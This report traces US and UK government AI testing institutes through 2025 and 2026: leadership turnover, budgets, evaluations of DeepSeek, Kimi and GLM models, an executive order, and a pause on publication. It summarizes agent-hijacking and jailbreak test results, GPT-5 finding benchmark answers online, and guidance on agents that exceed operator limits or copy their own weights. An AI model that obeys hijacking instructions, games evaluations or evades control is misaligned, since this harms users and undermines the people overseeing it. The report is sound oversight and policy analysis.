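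IFP advocates a bigger budget, so it has reason to estimate generously. But it also estimated that a minimal version, which would skip the military research programme and do only basic tests, would cost $26 million, nearly three-quarters more than CAISI had. When IFP published these figures, the White House had already asked Congress for $27 million for fiscal year 2027.

NIST did have money for other AI projects. In December 2025 it said it would spend up to $70 million over five years on an institute for AI in manufacturing. That is an average of up to $14 million a year, nearly as much as CAISI's budget.

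### Who led CAISI

Neither Lutnick's statement nor the slides on the change that NIST (2025) prepared a week later named a director for CAISI. Paul Christiano stayed on as head of AI safety. The center was under Craig Burkhardt, the acting director of NIST, who had returned to the agency in January 2025 as a White House appointee, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Craig Burkhardt*. Six of the seven other people on NIST's list of leadership changes that June also held acting posts.

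CAISI had no prominent director, so Lutnick often spoke for it publicly. This lasted until April 2026, when the administration chose Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, to lead the center, MeriTalk reported.

### The DeepSeek evaluation

CAISI published its first big evaluation under the new mandate on September 30, 2025. It tested models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had surprised the industry that January with R1, a strong and cheap model. Anyone could download R1's weights, so testers could run it without asking the company for access.

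CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1, its updated version R1-0528, and the newer V3.1. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and with Anthropic's Opus 4. Of these American models, only gpt-oss had downloadable weights. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, 13 of which measured performance. Some were public, and others were private benchmarks that CAISI had built with universities and federal agencies.

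NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model beat DeepSeek's V3.1 on almost every benchmark, with the largest gaps in hacking and software engineering. Many of the individual scores appear in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, a December 2025 follow-up on a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved.

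| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 50.5 |
| Cybench (hacking) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| MMMLU (knowledge, many languages) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 | 83.2 |
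| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 93.1 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 84.3 |

GPT-5's lead over V3.1 on Cybench is too large to be chance. The test has 40 tasks, so the standard error of the difference is at most about ten percentage points, and the lead is more than 33 points. But Opus 4 leads V3.1 by only seven points on the same test, which could easily be chance.

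V3.1 also scored higher than Opus 4 on the science test and both mathematics tests, and higher than gpt-oss on six of the eight benchmarks, though gpt-oss is a much smaller model. The size of the American lead therefore depends heavily on the subject and on which American model is compared.

CAISI also found that one American model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies as GPT-5 mini, cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's V3.1 for similar performance. MeriTalk incorrectly reported this as DeepSeek's models costing 35% more. The correct figure is about 54% more, because 1 divided by 0.65 is 1.54. The comparison covers one well-priced American model, so it does not show that American models are cheaper in general.

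CAISI's security tests included agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read while doing a job, such as an email or a web page, so that the agent follows the attacker instead of its user. In CAISI's simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords. Agents built on R1-0528, which CAISI considered DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to obey the attacker as agents built on the American frontier models.

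CAISI also sent the models openly malicious requests using a common jailbreak. R1-0528 answered 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American models. The 8% is for a single jailbreak, and it doesn't show that American safeguards would stop a determined attacker. In 2024, US AISI had found that most of the public jailbreaks it tried on Anthropic's Sonnet worked.

To measure political censorship, CAISI asked the models sensitive questions and counted how often their answers repeated inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives. DeepSeek's models did this four times as often as the American ones. CAISI also reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January, the month R1 came out, so the growth started from a low base.

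### Did the mandate shape the result?

Politics probably influenced the choice of DeepSeek as a target and the way the results were presented. The Action Plan had told CAISI to look for Communist Party talking points in Chinese models, and NIST wrote that the evaluation was a response to the plan. In the press release Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". His claim about DeepSeek's performance fits the hacking results, but on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, V3.1 was only about one point behind the best American model.

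Accurate scores can still mislead if officials choose in advance which faults to look for and in whose models. A test for Chinese Communist Party narratives can find Chinese political bias but not American political bias. CAISI also left some American models, including xAI's Grok, out of the comparison.

The measurements do not depend on Lutnick's opinion of them. DeepSeek's weights and many of the benchmarks are public, so sceptics can rerun much of the work, though not the private tests. CAISI also published evidence unfavourable to an American model. In separate work on cheating in evaluations, NIST reported three cases in which GPT-5 solved a Cybench challenge by finding the answer online, and found no such cases for DeepSeek's R1 or R1-0528. Even if those cases were three separate tasks that all counted toward GPT-5's published score, GPT-5 would still lead DeepSeek's V3.1 by about 26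 points without them.

CAISI's later reports on Chinese models also support the reply. NIST reported that CAISI's April 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 included two benchmarks that the developer could not have trained on. That summer, CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. According to NIST, it was also potentially harder to hijack or jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models. An office that only wanted to embarrass Chinese companies would have had little reason to publish those findings.

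The scores are therefore more trustworthy than the press release. The mandate clearly affected which models CAISI wrote about and what it looked for, but there is no sign that the mandate changed the scores.

The Kimi K2 Thinking report was much calmer and had no quotation from Lutnick. CAISI called Kimi the most capable Chinese model at its release in November 2025, but said it was still behind the leading American models. It described the improvement over V3.1 as modest, particularly in hacking and mathematics. This slightly understates Kimi's performance, since it scored nearly 14 points higher than V3.1 on CVE-Bench and had the best score of any model on one of the mathematics tests.

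The censorship test in that report used a larger set of questions, so its scores are not comparable with the earlier ones. Kimi's answers matched about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English, so a tester working only in English would have missed most of the censorship. Few people were using the model, which had a tenth as many downloads a month after its release as R1 had at the same point.

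### Methods work

CAISI continued to publish technical research that had little to do with China. In February 2026, it and another part of NIST released *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3), a report on the statistics of AI testing that addresses a common confusion about what a benchmark score means.

A tester may want to know how well a model does on the exact questions in a benchmark, which the report calls benchmark accuracy, or how well it would do on all similar questions, which is generalized accuracy. The average score can estimate both, but the uncertainty is different.

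Suppose a model always gets the same 50 questions right in a test of 100 and always gets the other 50 wrong. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 50%, and running the test again would give the same result. Its generalized accuracy is less certain, because another 100 similar questions might have been easier or harder. The usual formula, *s*/√*N*, gives a standard error of 0.5/√100, or five percentage points, which is reasonable for generalized accuracy but far too large for benchmark accuracy. The distinction can change a conclusion, because one model may be clearly better than another on a particular benchmark without good evidence that it is better on similar questions.

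The report recommends considering a tool from other sciences, the generalized linear mixed model. In its simplest form the tester assumes that

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* − *d*,

where *p* is the chance of a correct answer, *a* is the AI model's ability and *d* is the question's difficulty. The tester estimates abilities and difficulties together from all the results, treating the questions as a sample from a larger population. This can give a more precise estimate of generalized accuracy, provided the assumptions fit the data.

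CAISI tried the method on results from 22 models and three benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the models had especially low scores in chemistry, and the question writers' difficulty labels were a poor guide to which questions were hard for the models. The method can also separate two kinds of variation that an average score doesn't show. The models scored about 83% on both a set of word problems about tables and a set of logic puzzles. On the table problems, they were more consistent when answering the same question repeatedly, but their results varied more from one question to the next.

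This work is useful to anyone comparing models, whatever their politics. It also applies to CAISI's own reports, because a claim that American models are better at hacking is about generalized accuracy, while the scores come from particular sets of challenges.

### How much of the old programme survived

Several lines of research continued after the name change. US AISI had published work on agent hijacking in January 2025, and in 2026 NIST still described the subject as a key area for CAISI. CAISI also kept working with UK AISI. The international network of testing institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024, continued too, but dropped the word "safety" from its name. By December 2025 CAISI had voluntary testing agreements with multiple frontier developers. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026, cited two people familiar with CAISI's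 work who said it was still testing frontier models and doing research as it had under Biden.

Most of the technical programme therefore survived, but the work on fairness and on labelling AI-generated content ended. CAISI also changed what it told the public about American models. NIST's list of publications shows no report on an American model between June 2025 and March 2026 like the 2024 ones on Sonnet and o1. In September 2025 NIST instead referred readers to blog posts in which OpenAI and Anthropic described security problems that CAISI had helped them fix.

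## April to December 2026: short-lived directors, limits on publication and reporting to the White House

In April 2026 the Commerce Department hired Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to run CAISI. He held the job for less than a week. His successor stayed for three months, and then the center had only an acting head, while White House officials took a growing part in deciding what it did and what it could publish.

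### Burns, Fall and Raman

Burns started work on Monday, April 20. That Thursday the White House pushed him out because officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic, according to unnamed people who spoke to The Washington Post. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) quotes the newspaper's account. The administration had been fighting with Anthropic for months. The company had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had then declared it a supply chain risk.

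Commerce gave a different account. On the day Burns left, Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that he was still "in the onboarding process" when the department chose someone else. An official thanked him for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go in a different direction. Burns could have started work before finishing his paperwork, so both accounts could be right about his status. But they disagree about who made the decision, and only the Post's sources gave a reason for it.

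Later reports mostly follow the Post. Transformer wrote in July that the White House had stepped in, partly out of antipathy toward Anthropic. MeriTalk, summarising the Post, wrote that the White House acted once it realised where Burns had worked. If that is right, Commerce hired a director without first clearing the appointment with the people who could veto it.

Commerce replaced Burns with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. By May 5 he was speaking as CAISI's director about new access agreements with three developers, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). He resigned on July 20. Axios' *Scoop* then quoted a Commerce official as saying that the department had always intended the appointment to be temporary. But the spokesman who announced it in April had called Fall the center's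 "next Director" and given no time limit, so the department may have come up with this explanation after he resigned.

Arvind Raman took over as acting director of CAISI while also running the rest of NIST. Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, had become director of NIST on June 30. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) carried the Commerce Department's announcement of his acting role. The department told Axios it expected to name a permanent director in the coming weeks, but the center still didn't have one on November 8, almost sixteen weeks later.

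CAISI kept testing models despite the turnover. It finished assessing one Chinese model 12 days before Fall resigned and published its assessment of a second three days after the resignation. A director matters more when officials meet to decide what to do with the results, and CAISI had little influence in those meetings that summer.

### Executive Order 14409

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an order that set up a second route for government testing, with security agencies in charge (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The order covers only hacking ability and leaves out biological and chemical weapons, which are also part of CAISI's mandate.

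Trump gave the job jointly to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. They had 60 days, until August 1, to design a process with four steps:

1. The agencies build classified tests of what AI models can do in hacking, and set a threshold.
2. A developer asks the government whether a model it is working on reaches the threshold. If it does, the model becomes a "covered frontier model".
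3. The developer gives the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can strengthen the computer systems of critical infrastructure before attackers have anything similar.

Developers can decline to take part. Trump also specified in the order that it does not authorise requiring developers to get a licence or clearance before releasing a model.

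The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, which would normally come before the public release. The government could therefore see a model earlier than Gizmodo and others suggested when they described the 30 days as a period before wider release. A draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

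A covered frontier model is therefore any model that scores above a threshold the agencies had not yet set. The NSA's director makes the final decision on whether a model qualifies, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order doesn't define "covered frontier model", provides no new money and doesn't make clear which organisation would do the technical work.

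Keeping tests secret makes it harder to train a model to pass them, but developers cannot work out in advance whether their models will qualify, and outside researchers cannot check the results.

The order is less clear about who decides what leaves the classified process. The lead agencies are to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and the next sentence gives "such a determination" to the NSA's director. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, took this to mean that the director decides when sharing is appropriate (Office of Senator Ted Budd, letter of June 26, 2026). But "such a determination" more naturally refers to the threshold, because the agencies "determine" the threshold a few lines earlier. On that reading, the Treasury, the NSA and CISA decide together what to share. The order does not provide for telling the public anything.

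The text does not mention CAISI. CAISI's only link to the process is through NIST's director, whom the lead agencies must consult and who acts for the Commerce Secretary. The May draft had left the Commerce Secretary out of the consultations. Some officials thought Trump was giving a new group work that CAISI already did, The Wall Street Journal reported a week after the text was released.

### The order to stop publishing

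The same Journal article, published on June 9, reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies put the executive order into effect. CAISI would keep testing models and working with other agencies. The article relied on unnamed sources, and Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises it. A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, told the Journal that the president's AI agenda was a "whole-of-government effort".

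According to the Journal, the directive came amid growing concern that people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. That concern is a good reason to keep some details secret, such as a working jailbreak or a set of questions about dangerous pathogens, but a weaker reason to withhold scores. In 2024, US AISI and UK AISI reported that jailbreaks got past Sonnet's safeguards without telling readers how to repeat them.

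Budd addressed his letter to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Budd supported the NSA's new role and asked the administration to let CAISI work alongside it and publish its research "to the extent possible". The title of his press release, Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), left out that qualification.

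He argued that publishing findings helps other researchers, and that CAISI's experts had earned the trust of the leading developers. He also valued its public comparisons of Chinese and American models for warning businesses away from unsafe Chinese products. Both CAISI reports he cited were about DeepSeek. Three weeks later CAISI published another report on a Chinese model, though there is no evidence that the letter was the reason.

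### What the center published afterwards

By November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, went beyond the reported pause and stated that the center "has stopped publishing its research". This is wrong as a general statement, since NIST's list shows five publications by the center after the June directive, four of them from before the AP story.

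| Date in 2026 | Publication | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| July 17 | Assessment of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai | Foreign model |
| July 23 | Preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with UK AISI | Foreign model |
| September 17 | Assessment of the hacking ability of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | Foreign model |
| October | Practices for handling incidents in training and testing, with the NSA and CISA | Guidance |
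| November 24 | Draft on measuring uplift | Guidance |

The center published model evaluations faster after the directive than before it. It released three in the seven months from September 30, 2025 to May 1, 2026, and three more in the two months from July 17 to September 17, 2026. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reported that the third evaluation placed DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the American frontier. All six evaluations were of Chinese models. Two of the last three came out before August 1, the deadline for putting the executive order into effect, so officials had probably either exempted Chinese models from the pause or lifted it for them.

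These reports include American models for comparison. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives scores for Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. CAISI tested these models with some safeguards switched off to find out the most they could do. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in building attacks from 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The other benchmarks in the table are sets of tasks, and their scores are roughly the percentage solved.

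| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building attacks) | 21.4 | 57.2 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| CTF Archive Diamond (hacking challenges) | 39.3 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 70.5 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs, private) | 41.7 | 80.1 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing programs, public) | 75.3 | 89.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 91.4 | 92.9 | 90.9 | 95.5 |

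Five weeks after officials stopped CAISI's reports, partly out of concern about Mythos, CAISI published hacking scores for a version of Mythos. The directive therefore did not make every score for an American model secret. But the public no longer gets reports devoted to an American model, like those of 2024.

The GLM-5.2 report also shows why private tests are useful. Z.ai had placed its model's coding ability between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. GLM-5.2 scored about 12 points below Opus 4.8 on the public SWE-Bench Verified, but 19 points below it on PortBench, CAISI's own unpublished test. CAISI also found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker on PortBench than the older Opus 4.6.

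To compare models released at different times, CAISI combines their results on many benchmarks into one scale. A lead of *D* points multiplies the odds of solving a task by 10^(*D*/400). If one model solves half of a set of equally hard tasks, a model 400 points higher should solve about 91% of them (odds of 10 to 1). On this scale GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, so it was about six months behind overall. In hacking it was level with Opus 4.6 from February 2026, so it was about four months behind.

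GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, but it never refused on ten tasks that involved building an attack. NIST's summary, *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), adds that anyone who runs the model on their own computers can get around its safeguards, however strong they are.

The joint work with UK AISI was quicker and narrower. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared a week after Moonshot released the model and before the planned release of its weights. The two institutes tested whether Kimi K3 could carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

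The one success was on a network with no active defenders and a way in left open on purpose, so it shows a threat to small, badly protected companies more than to large ones. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, the most serious kind of break-in. The best American models did so on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

In September CAISI judged GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model at hacking. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a post by researchers at Anthropic, cites the finding and dates it to September 17. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, but here the post only repeats a published result.

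### The new guidance

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable AI agents. It deals with "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break its operator's limits. Cases where an attacker tricked the agent into misbehaving don't count, because the agent was then following someone's instructions. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become an incident.

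Much of the advice is ordinary computer security, such as giving an agent only the access it needs, restricting its network connections to an approved list, and building a way to stop it quickly. The three agencies also give some new advice, telling companies to expect that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in security settings, and to watch for ways an agent could copy its own weights or run a model without anyone monitoring it. After an incident, companies should notify the government and share information with the public.

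The center's October guidance addresses whether AI might escape human control, even though Lutnick had limited the center to "demonstrable" risks in June 2025. Two security agencies also put their names to the guidance. By the time it came out, there had been alarming reports of AI systems eluding their makers' control, and the risk was easier to demonstrate.

In November the center published a draft on measuring uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than without it. Uplift matters most for weapons, because a model that knows a lot about viruses may still add little to what a determined person could find in a library. NIST is accepting comments on the draft until February 22, 2027 (*Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026).

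On November 2, NIST also published a report on a May workshop about AI incidents, which more than 400 people had attended. NIST announced the report on behalf of its cybersecurity and privacy programme (*Workshop on SI Incident Management*, 2026), so it doesn't count as the center's own work.

The claim that publication stopped is accurate only for reports about American models, and CAISI had published none of those since it took that name in June 2025. The directive therefore didn't interrupt a running series, though it may have stopped reports that were in preparation. NIST's list of the center's work up to early December 2026 still has no new report on an American model, four months after the deadline for ending the pause.

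### Were there 40 published evaluations?

Some accounts of the June directive greatly overstated the loss. The Standing, for example, wrote in *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) that CAISI had "already published more than 40 model evaluations" that everyone could use as a common baseline.

NIST wrote in its May 5 press release, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were not yet public. CAISI did these evaluations under its agreements with developers. At that point, the public had full reports on very few models. US AISI had published reports on Sonnet and o1, and CAISI had published three on Chinese models. Those three probably don't count toward the 40, because CAISI could download the Chinese models without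 an agreement.

Almost all of the center's testing of American models was therefore already confidential before June. The center had done 40 evaluations, but outsiders could read about only a small part of its work and had to take the quality of the rest on trust.

### Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

Three days after the Journal's article, the administration forced the market's most powerful AI models offline. The main account is Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

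Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had found a jailbreak that worked on Anthropic's latest models, Mythos and Fable. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it. On June 12, at Trump's direction, Howard Lutnick called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to announce a letter imposing export controls, which restrict who may receive a technology abroad. Amodei read the letter, realised that Anthropic would have to take the models down, and called back that night. Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

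Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had solved the problem. CAISI and the NSA told the company that its changes were not good enough, and it made more. Agency heads gradually approved the result, and the models returned on July 1.

CAISI had a small part in the decision to block the models. According to Transformer, officials briefed Fall on what Mythos could do, and his staff seem to have tested it days before it went offline, but their results had little influence. Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle between people with access to the president. Commerce, CAISI's parent department, held the formal power, but Lutnick, Bessent, Cairncross and several White House aides reportedly weighed in. Fall's technical meetings with Anthropic took place the following Monday.

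Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* gave a similar account at the time. It identified Lutnick, Bessent, chief of staff Susie Wiles and Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council as the people with influence. Cairncross was in a dispute with Bessent over how far the Treasury should be involved. The article mentioned Fall once, as the official holding technical meetings in Washington while Lutnick negotiated abroad.

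CAISI played a larger part in lifting the controls, if the account of the fixes is right. That account comes from one unnamed US official, who had an interest in making the affair look like an orderly technical review. Even so, a company could not sell its best models for three weeks, partly because CAISI's testers were not satisfied with them. Lutnick's letter gave the center this leverage, which no voluntary agreement had ever done, and he could take it away.

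Cybersecurity experts wrote to the administration that other leading models had the same weakness Amazon had found in Anthropic's. CAISI could check this by trying the same jailbreak on each company's models under the same conditions, much as it had done with DeepSeek and the American models in 2025. A public comparison would have shown whether Anthropic deserved to be singled out, but the June directive prevented CAISI from publishing one.

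OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was still on hold on July 3, two days after Anthropic's models returned. OpenAI was in daily technical talks with the government but did not know what Anthropic had agreed to. The administration later approved the release. Transformer describes CAISI as only peripherally involved in that decision as well.

All this happened within weeks of an executive order in which Trump ruled out compulsory licences for AI models. That restriction covered only what officials did under the order, and Lutnick acted under export law. Axios described the result as effectively a licensing regime, though one without published criteria. Four days after the controls began, the Brennan Center, a legal institute, published *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), which blamed weakened agencies, contradictory impulses on regulation and openness to outside interests for undermining trust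 in federal oversight of AI. The point about outside interests fits the Mythos affair well, since the affair started with a call from one company about another company's product.

### A new name and the Super Intelligence Force

At the end of September Trump told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". In his view, AI's only problem was its branding (Morales, 2026, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*). Around the same time CAISI became CAISSI, with "super intelligence" in its full name.

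The center probably changed its name around September 30, when NIST last edited its topic page on AI, now titled *Super intelligence*. The center still used its old name for the GLM-5.3 assessment on September 17, and Reuters used the new one on October 12.

The center was given six tasks when it was renamed in June 2025, but this renaming seems to have resulted only from the change in vocabulary. The new name also doesn't mean that the center now works on machines more intelligent than people. The "SI agents" in the October guidance are what US AISI called AI agents in 2024.

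A few days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). He had met the heads of the largest AI companies the week before. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the force with three other officials. Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that it has no statutory authority.

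The Force is supposed to carry out a voluntary agreement between the White House and six frontier developers. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) explained that Clayton may let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards. That would put companies in charge of some of CAISSI's work. Trump had asked them for "tremendous self-policing", and by early November his administration had not said how it would check that they were doing it.

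### Reporting to the White House

On October 12 The Information, a technology news site, reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) summarises the report, which didn't name the officials. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with Commerce and said CAISSI's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI.

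According to the same report, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center six months earlier. That would have been around April, when Burns lost his job, and about two months before Cairncross helped stop the center's reports. If this is right, the plan for October would have formalised influence the two men already had.

In the AP story of November 8, two former government officials describe a looser arrangement, saying that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The headline goes further than the text, describing staff as already "reporting to the White House". Neither account establishes that any staff have been transferred, and the two may describe different stages of one plan. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about CAISSI, but pointed to the new Force and to a report on AI risks that Trump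 had commissioned from his council of science advisers.

Critics told the AP that the White House could politicise decisions about cybersecurity and biological weapons, and could change or tone down findings to suit the industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, argued for leaving such work to nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. Events in the spring and summer give the critics' worry some weight, because White House officials had, by the best available accounts, removed a director because of the director's former employer and stopped reports that the center would otherwise have been free to publish.

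Others think the center could gain from the move, because it would have more prominence near the president and perhaps more money. The Mythos affair is the best argument for this view, because CAISI had tested the model and still had little say in what happened to it. Transformer complained in July that nobody in the government or at the companies had any legal duty to listen to the center, but an official working close to Kratsios or Cairncross could get a hearing without one.

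The argument about money is weaker. Congress decides the center's budget, and the White House had already asked for a large increase before any report of the move. A supporter in the White House could push for that request, but an informal reporting line provides no funding. Three senior people is also a lot for such a small office to lend.

There is no evidence so far that anyone in the White House has changed a test result. Outsiders can check much of the work on Chinese models, but not the confidential evaluations of American models, where the White House would have the most reason to interfere. An informal reporting line makes any interference harder to detect, because it may leave no record of who asked for a change.

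## The UK institute: from safety to security in 2025, a new government in 2026

Britain also renamed its AI testing body and later moved it closer to the prime minister, but it kept growing. On February 14, 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute.

### What left the remit and what stayed

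When the institute opened in November 2023, the government had promised it would look at every kind of risk, from social harms such as bias and misinformation to the unlikely but extreme case of people losing control of AI altogether. Kyle narrowed that range, saying the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It would concentrate on how people could use AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

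He also gave the institute a new criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. One of the team's first subjects would be AI-made images of child sexual abuse. The institute would also work more closely with the defence ministry's research laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre, which helps protect British networks.

"Security" is normally a narrower word than "safety" because it suggests an attacker, while safety also covers accidents. The government had earlier defined AI safety as preventing and reducing harms from AI "whether accidental or deliberate", according to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026). Taken literally, the new name would have excluded research on whether an AI system could escape its developer's control, because that can happen without an attacker.

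In practice that research continued. The agenda that the institute published in May 2025 still covered loss of control and alignment, which is the problem of getting AI systems to behave as people intend. In mid-2026 the AI Security Institute listed seven examples of its research areas, and three of them dealt with this end of the range:

- alignment, or how reliably AI systems behave as intended;
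- control, or how people can oversee a system that is somewhat misaligned;
- autonomy, which includes whether a system can do its own AI research, copy itself or evade attempts to control it.

The other four were hacking, safeguards, AI's influence on people's views, and how society can withstand the spread of AI. The last two are social questions, so Kyle had not removed all of them. The institute was also putting more than £15 million into grants for outside researchers.

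Critics focused on bias. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, said he was deeply concerned that the government had explicitly cut bias from the institute's scope. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers, made a related complaint 19 months later. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), credits the government with important steps on some risks, especially in national security, but describes the law on other harms as "patchy and confused". The report's examples include software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and software that flags workers for disciplinary action without good reason.

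Those examples also show the limits of what UK AISI could have done about bias. Whether a prison's software discriminates depends heavily on the prison's data and on how staff use the results, so testing a general-purpose model before release would miss much of the problem. The institute's published tests of Sonnet and o1 in late 2024 had not measured bias. The stronger complaint is that the government removed bias from the institute's work without clearly assigning it to another body. The joint committee found that many regulators deal with some harms from AI but that no single body coordinates them.

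### How far Britain was following Washington

The timing made people suspicious, because Kyle announced the new name three days after Vice President Vance's speech in Paris. In a January 29 letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) had still referred to the "steps we are taking to ensure AI safety" and enclosed the final International AI Safety Report.

Kyle may also have ruled out work on bias and freedom of speech to avoid a quarrel with Washington. The new American administration was accusing foreign governments of using technology rules to censor people, and Trump's January order had attacked "ideological bias" in AI.

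The government gave a domestic explanation. Kyle called the change the logical next step in its approach to AI and said the institute's work would stay the same. Ministers had also objected that the Paris declaration did not say enough about national security, so the renaming at least fitted their stated reason for not signing. Britain also acted before the United States, where NIST removed safety and fairness from its consortium agreement in early March and the Commerce Department took "safety" out of the American institute's name in June.

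There is no direct evidence that anyone in Washington asked for the new name. Most likely, British ministers already wanted to emphasise national security and economic growth, and the new US administration gave them a reason to do it quickly and in language it would like. The British government also kept paying for research on alignment and control, which it would have had little reason to do if it were simply copying American policy.

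If Kyle hoped to protect the relationship between the two institutes, he succeeded for a while. In September 2025 Britain and the United States promised to advance the partnership between UK AISI and CAISI, including by exchanging staff and improving how they measure AI models, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. A year later the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from the British institute, which did not regain access for 17 days.

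### Money and staff

The institute's public figures come from different officials at different times and don't form a neat annual series, but they all point upward.

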